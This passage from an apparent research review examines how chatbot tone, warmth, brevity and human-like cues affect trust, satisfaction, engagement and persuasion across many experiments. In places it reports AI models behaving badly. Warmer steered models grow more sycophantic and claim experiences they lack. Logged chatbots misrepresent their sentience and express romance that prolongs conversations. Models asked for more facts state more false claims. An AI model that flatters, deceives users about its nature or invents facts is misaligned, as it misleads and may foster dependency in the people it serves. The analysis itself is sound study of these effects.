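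The results for trust are clearer. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave participants 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any share to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the chatbot then decided how much to return. Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.20. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because participants had money at stake.

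The experiment measured a narrow kind of trust, however. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, which would make a sensible person wary of it however warmly it had just talked about cooking. Accepting a chatbot's advice about a recipe or a medicine is a different decision. Participants didn't report more trust overall when asked about it either, but the experiment could have missed an effect on trust in advice that matters to the user.

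Engagement rose, with people sending more messages to the most human-like version than to the plainest one (d = 0.25). Both people and the chatbot wrote more, although nobody had told the chatbot to, and the researchers suspect that each encouraged the other. Follow-up questions also invite answers, so that one cue may account for part of the increase.

The effects on trust and engagement differed by country. In Brazil, the human-like designs were associated with greater willingness to use the AI again, more engagement, higher stated trust and a stronger tendency to see the AI as a friend. In Japan, the design bundle alone (emojis and slang, without the sociability bundle's extra warmth) lowered willingness to use the AI again, stated trust and the tendency to see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with human-like machines, may be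 quicker to find such cues insincere.

The researchers call these analyses exploratory, which is appropriate because six countries, six outcomes and three human-like versions give 108 comparisons with the plain chatbot. If the designs had no effect, about five of those would still look significant by chance. The patterns in Brazil and Japan each appear across several related questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but answers to related questions tend to rise and fall together. It is well supported that human-like design doesn't raise trust on average, but the finding that it raises trust in Brazil and lowers it in Japan needs to be repeated with more people in each country.

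### Satisfaction and success on a task

Derner and colleagues measured both satisfaction and task success in their map experiment, where a GPT-4.1 chatbot called NAVI helped people find an embassy. On a scale from 19 to 133, satisfaction was about 102 among the 155 people who had the friendly version and about 96 among the 157 who had the direct one (d = 0.36). In the friendly group 76 per cent chose the right building, against 62 per cent in the direct group, a difference of 14 percentage points (interval 4 to 24).

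Participants did not learn whether they had picked the right building, and those who had were not detectably more satisfied than those who had not. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to pick the right building. A company that judged NAVI by its satisfaction scores would therefore have learned little about how many users picked the wrong building.

The satisfaction questionnaire also favours friendliness. It was written for conversations between people and includes items on whether NAVI "genuinely wanted to get to know me" and whether the participant and NAVI could laugh together easily. The two styles scored similarly on simpler questions. Out of seven, the friendly version scored 5.12 for seeming natural and human-like and 6.16 for helpfulness, while the direct version scored 4.92 and 5.98. Neither difference was statistically significant.

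Derner and colleagues looked for differences between men and women, since some earlier research suggests that women respond more to supportive communication. Among women, the odds of success were 2.9 times as high with the friendly version as with the direct one. Among men, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. But the two effects did not differ significantly (p = .14), so the study doesn't show that friendliness helps women more than men. Derner and colleagues warn designers against assigning styles by gender on this evidence.

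People sent about as many messages to the friendly version as to the other, and the messages were about as long. This differs from the six-country experiment, probably because of the task. Someone looking for an embassy stops asking once they think they have found it, while a chat about food can go on as long as it is pleasant.

Tone may also explain less of the higher success rate than it seems to. The friendly chatbot also repeated the directions to confused users, while the direct one was instructed to be "direct, brief, curt" and never to suggest a follow-up question. Repeating the directions would make it easier for lost users to find the route again, whether or not the wording was warm.

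The people who had only written directions did best of all, which Derner and colleagues put down to the extra effort of holding a conversation. But both chatbots had instructions to hold back certain details until the user asked, for example that the correct church was the tallest one and that the correct castle had four towers. The written directions included all these details, so the chatbot users were partly at a disadvantage because they had to guess which questions to ask. People using a chatbot that volunteered the details might have done much better.

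### Whether longer replies seem more empathetic

Parents in the vaccine trial rated the brief chatbot less empathetic, perhaps because people take length as a sign of care. SENSE-7, a study of how empathetic users find AI in conversation, found no effect of reply length on their ratings. This is evidence against the simplest version of that idea, in which each extra sentence makes a reply seem slightly more empathetic.

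In most of the experiments on warmth, the warmer chatbot also wrote more, so some of the gains that the researchers attribute to warmth could come from length. Derner and colleagues found that their friendly version wrote more words per turn. Sun and Wang told their neutral chatbot to be concise, and InfoBot, the machine-like German chatbot, was concise too. In the six-country experiment, the human-like chatbots wrote more without instructions to do so.

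The explanations that GPT-5 wrote for the older adults give a better hint, because the facts were the same in every style. For the rubbish reminder, based on what Arthur had told Robin, the printed versions compare as follows:

| Style | Words | Result for empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 29 | clearly higher than disagreeable |
| Disagreeable | 23 | |
| Enthusiastic | 26 | not detectably different from terse |
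| Terse | 15 | |

The enthusiastic reply is almost twice as long as the terse one, but it did not make the assistant seem detectably more empathetic. The assistant did seem clearly more empathetic when it gave the agreeable reply, which is only six words longer than the disagreeable one. This suggests that extra words mattered when they were considerate, however many there were. The evidence is tentative because the word counts come from a single example. The empathy scores also leaned towards the enthusiastic version, which a random listener would rate higher about 60 per cent of the time, so length may have had a small effect that went undetected.

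These replies were also all very short, and length may matter differently when users have more to ask. A chatbot can be polite about a bin in one sentence, but three sentences leave little room to respond to a parent who is worried about side effects. Length may not help in itself, but a strict limit could remove the parts of a reply that people recognise as caring. That would fit both the null result in SENSE-7 and the low ratings in the vaccine trial.

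An experiment could test this by comparing a short reply with two longer ones, one padded with general remarks and one that addresses more of the user's concerns. If only the fuller reply seemed more empathetic than the short one, length would matter only because it lets a reply address more concerns.

### Which cues recur

The table lists the main cues in the experiments and which version of the chatbot had each one. "Design" and "sociability" are Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' two bundles of cues.

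| Cue | Sun and Wang | Mathur and colleagues | Silva Luna and colleagues (chat) | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Derner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or polite wording | complimentary | agreeable | Kai | sociability | friendly |
| Praise or encouragement | complimentary | not specified | not specified | not specified | friendly |
| Human name or picture | none | same in all | Kai | design | none |
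| Slang or emojis | complimentary (some slang) | none | not specified | design | not specified |
| Concise replies | neutral | terse | InfoBot | neither | direct |

The chatbots used warm or polite wording in every experiment where people felt a stronger sense of company, rated the chatbot as more empathetic or were more satisfied. This wording affected people's answers about their relationship with the chatbot most and their answers about its competence least. Some of the chatbots also praised users, although Sun and Wang's results suggest that praise stops seeming sincere when the chatbot agrees with everything.

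None of the experiments varied responsiveness on its own, so the evidence comes from the ten-country study, in which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what had made the chatbot feel human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent how well the chatbot understood their perspective and 23 per cent its speed. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned warmth. People can be wrong about what shaped their impressions, though, and warmth clearly affected ratings in the experiments. The coding was also rough. Two researchers sorted a sample of the answers and agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model then sorted all 1,100. Still, the answers suggest that warm phrases such as "Aww" will not make a chatbot seem human if it misreads its user.

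There is little evidence that slang and emojis have the same effects as warmth. Only the six-country experiment deliberately varied them, and it did so together with a name, a picture and the timing of replies. This combination made the chatbot seem more human by about as much as warmth did. It did not raise trust on average, and the Japanese results suggest that in some places casual cues may put people off without warmth. Enthusiasm, which designers often add along with slang, didn't detectably improve any rating among the older adults.

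The colder chatbot was usually the briefer one. None of these five experiments tested a chatbot that was both warm and brief, seemingly because researchers assume that a friendly chatbot is talkative and an impersonal one is curt. Yet many designers have a warm, brief chatbot in mind when they ask for a conversational tone, and the vaccine trial tested something close to that. The poor result in that trial does not contradict the good results for warmth here, because the warm chatbots in these experiments could give longer replies.

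The comparisons also make the friendly chatbots look better, because each was tested against a chatbot told to be factual, professional, curt or uncooperative, and none against a language model in its default style. GPT-4o is friendly by default. In the ten-country study, 68 per cent of people called it at least somewhat human-like, even though its prompt didn't tell it to act human and barred it from claiming to be human. Adding "be warm and encouraging" to such a model's prompt should therefore produce a smaller gain than these experiments report.

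## Experiments that measure whether people are persuaded

Liking a chatbot is neither necessary nor sufficient for following its advice, so ratings of warmth or trust can't show on their own whether a tone persuades. An experiment also has to record people's decisions or opinions and check whether they shift along with the ratings.

### A charity collector that people trusted less

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people in the EU and Britain chat for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Alex had one of eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The optimistic Alex told success stories, while the pessimistic one focused on loss and death and never mentioned hope. The prompt kept every reply under 50 words. Participants then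 decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give to the charity.

People trusted the pessimistic Alex less (by 0.22 points), thought it less competent (by 0.37 points) and felt clearly worse after talking to it. Genç and colleagues had also expected it to collect less money, but it collected slightly more. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation and only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = .05). It was also one of three such comparisons, and donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities as a whole (p = .07). This is weak evidence that a pessimistic personality raises donations, but better evidence that a chatbot can be trusted somewhat less and still collect as much money.

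Across the whole sample, people who trusted Alex more did give more. Each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. If trust and competence had caused those donations, the pessimistic Alex should have collected about 55 cents less per person than the optimistic one:

0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

Genç and colleagues lean towards explaining the mismatch by saying that sad stories moved people enough to outweigh the lost trust, and they warn that pessimistic language could exploit people's feelings to make them comply. But the personalities made no detectable difference to how much people sympathised with the cause, and people who felt better after the chat gave more. A simpler explanation is that people already inclined to give also rated Alex more favourably. If so, a tone that raised trust would not necessarily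 raise donations.

The study also used imaginary money and had no group that didn't talk to Alex, so the results compare eight versions of Alex but don't show that any of them persuaded anyone. Only 59 per cent of 193 people in a separate check could tell whether Alex was authoritative or submissive, so finding no effect of that trait is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. People did notice the rational Alex, which used more numbers and seemed more competent, but it collected no more than the emotional one, though the prompt told every version to make up realistic data and stories.

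### Feeling pushed, and feeling bored

Advice can backfire when people feel pushed. Psychologists use the term reactance for this resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. A person told they shouldn't have a burger may want it more.

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested which style of advice provokes the least reactance. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine situations such as having high blood pressure but planning a fast-food dinner. Participants told their plan to a chatbot running GPT-4o, which advised against it in one or two sentences. The direct chatbot gave orders ("You should not use a hosepipe"). The polite one made suggestions, such as asking whether the person had considered a salad. The hesitant one blurted out its disapproval and then corrected itself, often saying "um", "oh" and "I mean". Each person went through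 two scenarios with the same style.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Direct | Polite | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| *Share of written answers* | | | |
| Would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| No effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The hesitant chatbot sounded most like informal talk. Participants called it human and funny, and one compared it to a sarcastic friend. It also annoyed people about as much as the direct one did, and some felt shamed by it. The polite chatbot was the most persuasive, but many people found it bland, and one expected to forget what it said.

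Cox and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping people engaged. So far, only the reactance half has good support. The three styles did not differ detectably in how much they made people stop and think, so the polite chatbot's dullness did no measurable harm within a single message. Boredom might matter more by the tenth reminder from a diet app, but each participant saw only two messages.

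The analysis also treats the 316 responses as if they came from 316 people. Somebody who dislikes a chatbot in one scenario will probably dislike it in the next, so the results are less certain than they appear. The polite chatbot's lead over the direct one is large enough to hold up despite this problem, but the hesitant chatbot's lead over it (p = .02) might not be.

More importantly, participants were defending a plan that the researchers had given them, and someone who has been told to want a pizza can easily give it up. Even so, they rated the polite chatbot's persuasiveness below the midpoint of 4 on average, so they leaned towards disagreeing that its message was convincing.

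### Sympathy from a chatbot that doesn't understand

A Belgian experiment tested sympathetic wording on a real decision, whether to get vaccinated (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023, *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*). The participants were 196 Dutch-speaking adults who had not yet been vaccinated against COVID-19. They put their questions to VaccinChat, a scripted chatbot that matched each question to a prewritten answer. For about half of them, many of the answers included extra phrases, such as "Good question!", "I understand your concern" or a reminder that the choice was theirs. The rest received the same answers without those phrases, so this comparison isolates the effect of wording better than most.

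The researchers expected the phrases to make people feel freer to decide, and so less resistant, but on average they did not. Perceived autonomy, on a five-point scale, was 2.94 with the phrases and 3.05 without. Willingness to use the chatbot again was 3.15 with them and 3.45 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .08).

The effect of the phrases depended on how often the chatbot replied that it did not understand the question. The published estimates imply roughly this relationship:

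effect of the phrases on perceived autonomy = 0.03 − 3.36 × share of replies that were "I don't understand"

The phrases made no difference for people whose chatbot understood every question. People asked eight or nine questions on average, and if the chatbot failed to understand one question out of eight, the phrases lowered perceived autonomy by about 0.39 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. This fits the idea of expectancy violation, since a chatbot that says it understands people's worries raises expectations that it then disappoints.

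The result depends on few people, because 78 per cent of participants never saw such a reply. Trzebiński and colleagues found no similar pattern in three other measures of the conversation's quality, including the share of correct answers, which averaged only 53 per cent. Perhaps people notice an admission of failure more readily than a wrong answer. The questionnaire is broader than its name suggests, since it included questions about whether the chatbot answered completely and whether people had confidence in it, as well as whether they felt free to choose.

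Among people with many failed replies, the phrases had a tiny estimated indirect effect on intention to get vaccinated, through perceived autonomy, of −0.06 on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers report no total effect on intention. Sympathetic wording may have irritated some users, but there is little sign that it changed their minds about the vaccine.

### Advertisements that chat

Advertisers often just want people to like the advertisement, a more modest goal than that of health services. Chen's *Should Chatbot Ads Be Chatty* summarises an experiment by Yuan Sun, Jin Chen and S. Shyam Sundar in which 414 adults received an advertisement from a chatbot. The chatbot looked either human or machine-like, was more or less interactive, and presented the product through either a story or facts. The more interactive version improved people's attitudes to both the chatbot and the advertisement.

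Chen's summary attributes this to both a stronger sense of social presence and fewer disappointed expectations. The abstract of the published article, *Chatbot ads with a human touch* (2024), attributes the general effect only to the expectations. It mentions social presence only for the machine-like chatbot, which was more persuasive when it was interactive and told a story. The general role of social presence may not have held up in the final analysis.

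IPR, a public-relations research institute, reports that people liked the advertisement most when an interactive, machine-like chatbot told a story, and least when a less interactive, human-looking chatbot listed facts. A human appearance therefore did not make up for less responsive replies. Greater interactivity also raised people's intentions towards the product, while stories made them less aware that the advertiser was trying to persuade them.

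Stories seem to have an advantage over facts here, but the main outcome was how much people liked an advertisement. Facts play a much larger role in experiments that measure opinions on disputed questions.

### The case that information does the persuading

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how language models persuade. The UK government's AI Security Institute led the work. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, researchers used 19 language models to try to move British adults towards a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

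Each model received one of eight prompts, assigned at random. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and another was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Several others used strategies from research on how people persuade each other, including storytelling, moral reframing (linking the stance to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before making any argument.

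The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best prompt moved opinions 1.4 points more than the basic one. Deep canvassing, the closest of the eight prompts to building rapport, did worse than the basic prompt, as did moral reframing.

This may be partly because participants could take at most ten turns and took about seven on average, so a model that spends its first few turns listening has fewer left in which to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues add that such strategies may suit human persuaders better, for example if people find an AI less empathetic. The study tests the idea behind conversational tone, that a model persuades by building a relationship, but it does not test tone directly because none of the prompts varied how formally the model wrote.

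To see why the information prompt worked, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The newest version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to use information and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

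That leaves more than half unexplained, and one experiment suggests that something besides the number of claims matters. At every turn, the researchers had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. For the open models they had trained themselves, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the gain. The second model may have picked better facts, facts that answered the user more directly, or simply better writing.

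Hackenburg and colleagues call this count "information density", but it measures claims per conversation, not per sentence. A model can therefore score higher either by packing more facts into each reply or by writing longer replies. The distinction matters to designers deciding how short a chatbot's replies should be.

The extra facts were also less reliable. About 81 per cent of all the claims were accurate, but the newest GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the prompt asked for information, plausibly because a model asked for more and more facts runs out of good ones. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model that the researchers told to make facts up made more false claims but was not detectably more persuasive.

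### Taking away the facts, or the rapport

A more direct test is to remove one part of a chatbot's approach and see whether it still persuades people. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand did this in *Just the facts*, an experiment on chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories. They compared eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4, using 1,297 participants in total.

Belief in the conspiracy fell in nearly all versions of the experiment. It fell when the chatbot announced that it meant to change people's minds, when people were asked to debate it, when it gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its explanations concise. The exception was a chatbot told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence, which had no effect even though it could still be friendly and sympathetic and appeal to values or emotions.

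Rand told Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, that the debunking chatbot is polite and normally builds a lot of rapport. In the reverse test, researchers told it to stop building rapport and just present the facts, and it worked equally well. Rand concluded that politeness isn't the key, but expected an outright rude chatbot to do worse. Such a result would fit the low ratings that older adults gave the disagreeable voice assistant.

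Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter little to persuasion. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which conversations with an AI still reduced these beliefs when participants perceived it as human. If people were persuaded mainly because they trust machines to be objective, or because they felt they were in human company, this perception should have made more of a difference.

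These results are strong evidence that facts are necessary for debunking, but weaker evidence that rapport adds nothing. Each of the eight versions had about 160 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two versions. The gap in intention between the two vaccine chatbots was about half that, and an experiment this size would usually not detect it. Facts may also be unusually persuasive against conspiracy theories, because these are claims about what happened. Whether to vaccinate a child or give money to wildlife depends on fears, habits and priorities as well as facts.

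Participants' own explanations match the experimental result here. Those who felt persuaded overwhelmingly mentioned the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach. The colorectal screening trial suggests, however, that such explanations can be wrong.

### Why a limit on reply length could weaken persuasion

If persuasion depends on the facts a model supplies, instructing it to keep replies short can make it less persuasive, even if users like the shorter replies. A three-sentence reply has room for two or three facts at most. Users can make up for this by asking more questions, but they have to know what to ask. In the vaccine trial, parents sent the brief chatbot more messages, but these did not make up for its shorter replies.

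Hackenburg and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose (the number is invented) that the default vaccine chatbot made ten checkable claims per conversation. Its replies were about as dense in evidence as the brief chatbot's, so the brief one would have made about 4.3 claims in its 377 words, against ten in 873. The persuasive cost would be:

(10 − 4.3) × 0.30 ≈ 1.7 points

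The observed gap in intention was about 3.2 points, and its interval easily includes 1.7. The estimate applies a figure from British politics to a vaccine decision, so it shows only that lost information could plausibly account for much of the gap.

The concise debunking chatbot still worked, which is evidence against this explanation. Both results could hold if a concise reply can keep the facts that matter most. Someone who believes in a conspiracy usually has a particular reason, which one well-chosen fact may answer, whereas a hesitant parent may have several worries, most of which a short reply doesn't address. It may also matter that the debunking chatbot was instructed to present its evidence concisely, while the vaccine chatbot was instructed to be conversational, without guidance on what to leave out.

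The vaccine trial's correlation between heavy use of evidence and lower intention to vaccinate does not necessarily contradict Hackenburg and colleagues. They assigned prompts at random, so sceptics were equally likely to get each one. Parents in the vaccine trial partly determined how much evidence they received, so the sceptical ones may have received more.

Two parents might both put their chance of vaccinating at 30 out of 100. One has not got round to it, asks where to book, receives three facts and moves to 50. The other distrusts the vaccine, demands proof, receives ten facts and moves to 36. The evidence helped the second parent, who would have stayed at 30 without it, but an analysis of these two conversations would find that more evidence goes with lower intention. Adjusting for their earlier answers would not correct this, because those were identical.

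This does not prove that evidence helped the parents in the trial. Some may have found a stream of facts alarming or pushy, as reactance would predict. To find out, researchers would have to assign the amount of evidence at random while holding the tone and length of the replies constant, which neither study did.

The charity and diet experiments come closer to holding length constant. Genç and colleagues capped all replies at 50 words, and Cox and colleagues capped them at two sentences. Style clearly affected how people felt, and in the diet experiment it also affected what they said they would do. These results fit the idea that style matters most when a message contains little information, but neither experiment can show how much style matters in a long, informative conversation.

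### Whether the conversation itself persuades

Conversation with a chatbot could itself persuade people, by letting them raise objections and get answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders. The two were about equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.09). The models' persuasiveness relative to humans did not differ reliably between single messages and interactive conversations (p = .525).

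The analysis found that language models have no detectable extra advantage over people in conversation. This does not show that conversation adds nothing, because the analysis compares language models with humans in each format. If conversation made both of them twice as persuasive, the gap between them would still be zero.

It is uncertain whether conversations persuade people better than single messages, because the studies are few and differ so much. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed format, model and topic together, single messages did worse by about half a standard deviation. They warn that this analysis probably fits the data too closely, since it estimates six quantities from 12 results. The effect of format is also hard to separate from the effects of model and topic. All five comparisons using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 involved single messages, and all three using Claude involved conversations.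 Only the GPT-4 comparisons included both formats, but their conversations were about politics and their single messages were about health.

Experiments that compare conversations directly with static messages are more informative. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and a conversation with it moved them by 9.0. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* also reports an advantage for conversation. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, five-turn chats with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations among 789 Americans, compared with reading a fact sheet or chatting about something else.

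The colorectal screening trial found no clear advantage for conversation, and in the vaccine trial a government text did at least as well as either chatbot. The information account could reconcile these results. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a 200-word message with conversations averaging nine minutes, which had far more room for facts. The government vaccine text was about three times as long as that message and denser in evidence than the chatbots' replies. Conversation may therefore look persuasive next to a short message but lose its advantage next to a thorough one. Unlike a fact sheet, though, a conversation may be able to find the facts that matter to a particular person.

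## Evidence from live services, transcripts and repeated use

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes about a subject the researchers had chosen. The main exception is Crolic and colleagues' analysis of telecommunications customers' chats. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes can leave when they like and may come back. A customer in a hurry may not care about tone, and a daily user may tire of a manner that was charming at first.

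### A chatbot that buys used clothes

Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, tested human-like cues on real customers. They built a Facebook Messenger chatbot for an American shop that buys and sells used women's clothing. Customers told the chatbot what they wanted to sell, and it made a cash offer. Those who accepted gave their address, name and phone number and received a shipping label. The researchers switched three sets of cues on or off at random:

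- a human name, informal wording and signs that the chatbot was reading and typing ("Hi I'm Teddy" instead of "Hello I am an automated service bot")
- a delay before each message, as if someone were typing at 70 words a minute
- a joke just before the offer

In late 2018, 323 customers started a conversation and 27 completed a sale. The completion rate was about 2.6 per cent with none of the cues, 9.3 per cent with one set, 7.6 per cent with two and 13.4 per cent with all three. Only the rate with all three sets was clearly higher than the rate with none.

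These percentages rest on very few sales. They are consistent with one sale among about 43 customers who had the plain chatbot and six among about 44 who had all the cues. With numbers that small, chance would produce such a gap about 11 per cent of the time. The second experiment is more convincing. In the summer of 2019, 546 customers used either the plain chatbot or one with only the first set of cues, and the cues raised completion by about 5 percentage points (p = .046). The result is only just statistically significant, but the outcome is a completed transaction, which participants can't inflate as they can a questionnaire rating. It is also easier to interpret than the time and turn counts in the vaccine trial, which pointed in opposite directions. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of informal wording from the effects of the name and the typing signs.

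The cues seemed to matter most when the chatbot asked for personal details. About four of the 43 customers with the plain chatbot gave the size of their box, but only one of them went on to give a name and phone number. With all three sets of cues, about seven of 44 gave the box size, and all seven went on to give a name and phone number. Schanke and colleagues suggest that a human-like chatbot makes people more comfortable sharing information. Gretry found the opposite for intimate information, but a phone number is not very embarrassing to share, and the sale requires one.

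The researchers also randomly varied each customer's offer around the shop's normal $3.50 per item, usually within about 70 cents. When the chatbot used all three sets of cues, each extra dollar per item went with a completion rate about 15 percentage points higher, but the offer made no detectable difference with the plain chatbot. Schanke and colleagues think people treat an offer from a human-like chatbot as they would one from a person, so they consider whether it is fair or start to negotiate.

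If that is right, a friendly chatbot helps a shop less when its offers are poor. In the researchers' model, an offer 50 cents below the usual price gives a completion rate of about 5 per cent with either chatbot, so the cues give no advantage. But the model is unreliable here. Nobody can tell how price affects sales in a group with only one sale, and for generous offers the model predicts a completion rate below zero for the plain chatbot. The customers of the human-like chatbot may look more sensitive to price only because enough of them sold something for an effect of price to show.

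In a smaller test, 52 paid participants used the chatbot with all the cues, either under a human name or under the title "Customer Service Chatbot". They liked the version with the title more, although the evidence is weak (p < .10). Schanke and colleagues suggest that a human name raises expectations that the chatbot soon fails to meet. If so, a shop might be able to keep the informal wording and drop the human name.

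### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

The experiment included only each shop customer's first conversation, so it can't show whether the cues would have worked on a regular seller. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied repeated use. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their personal lives and wellbeing, and half debated government policy.

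The researchers set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the pattern made the model's replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The researchers tested five doses from −1 to +1, with about 400 participants each. A dose of 0 left the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged.

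An advantage of a steering vector over a system prompt is that users can't easily change the chatbot's manner by asking. In simulated conversations, the user asked the chatbot to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. A tone set by a prompt may therefore not last long in live use if the user wants a different one.

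The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold, in points | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | not given separately |
| Helpful | +0.2 | no detectable change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
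| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | asked before and after the month |

People found the warm versions more engaging from the first day, but the warm versions' engagement scores fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold versions' scores rose by 0.19. The warm versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, though the gap would have closed in about eleven more if both trends had continued in a straight line. Law and colleagues suspected that the effect of a friendly manner wears off within a few minutes, but here it faded over weeks.

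People liked the moderately warm version (+0.5) best, and it also produced the most attachment. The warmest version did worse on both. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Besides using friendly words, their warm model joked, simulated emotion and claimed experiences it hadn't had, and these behaviours may well be what put people off the warmest version.

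Kirk and colleagues were mainly interested in whether liking a chatbot (finding the conversations pleasant) and wanting it (feeling an urge to go on having them) rise and fall together. The two did so for 63 per cent of participants. But 23 per cent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person falls into this group for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

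"Dependency" is a strong word for these data. The researchers measured wanting by asking people how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, and the rise came mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Some participants may have been sad that a pleasant, paid routine was ending. The warm and cold versions differed only slightly in how fast sadness grew, by roughly 3 points over the month, and the difference was only just significant (p = .045). At the end, participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44 per cent did, but the warm versions did not get detectably more goodbyes than the cold ones.

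The better evidence is the stated wish for AI companionship. It was higher after a month with a warm version, whereas in a parallel trial with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference a month later. This is still a statement of intent, and because participants received £12 an hour and bonuses for completing each week, the trial can't show who would have come back unpaid. Dropout did not differ between the versions, so it gives no sign that warmth kept people in the study.

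The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, agreeing with users more readily. On a standard test, sycophantic answers rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, doses slightly beyond the range used in the trial. So the trial can't separate the effects of a friendly manner from those of a tendency to agree. Sun and Wang varied the two separately and found that praise seemed less sincere from a chatbot that took the user's side.

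Other studies of longer use have mixed results. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed people who used a chatbot as an exercise coach for up to six weeks, with or without empathetic wording. People with the empathetic version tended to do better on step counts and on intention to follow its advice, but the wording had no consistent effect on how people saw the chatbot. Ratings rose modestly over time, with no apparent wear-off. Dropout could explain this, since 18 people did not complete all six weeks and those who stay with a coach are probably the ones who like it. Kirk and colleagues' cold versions also gained over time, so people may also get used to whatever chatbot they have.

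Novelty can also keep people using a chatbot during a study and then wear off. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants used a companion chatbot every day and others played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users said they had continued after it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. Only 6 chatbot users were still continuing at that point, compared with 26 players. The study didn't vary tone, so it doesn't show whether people would have used a plainer chatbot for longer.

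Chat logs include people whom no trial would recruit. Some of the users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as it was after other messages. It was more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

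The logs are valuable because no trial could ethically reproduce conversations like these. But they can't show that the romantic messages kept people talking, because a user who is already absorbed is more likely both to write or elicit such messages and to carry on for hours. The study controlled for how far into the conversation each message came, but that doesn't measure how attached the user already was.

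### What people vote for

Many more people have judged chatbots by voting than by taking part in trials. On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two language models and vote for the better one. They write their own requests, so they have some interest in the answers. The site ranks models by their wins, which raises the question of how much a model's style helps its rank.

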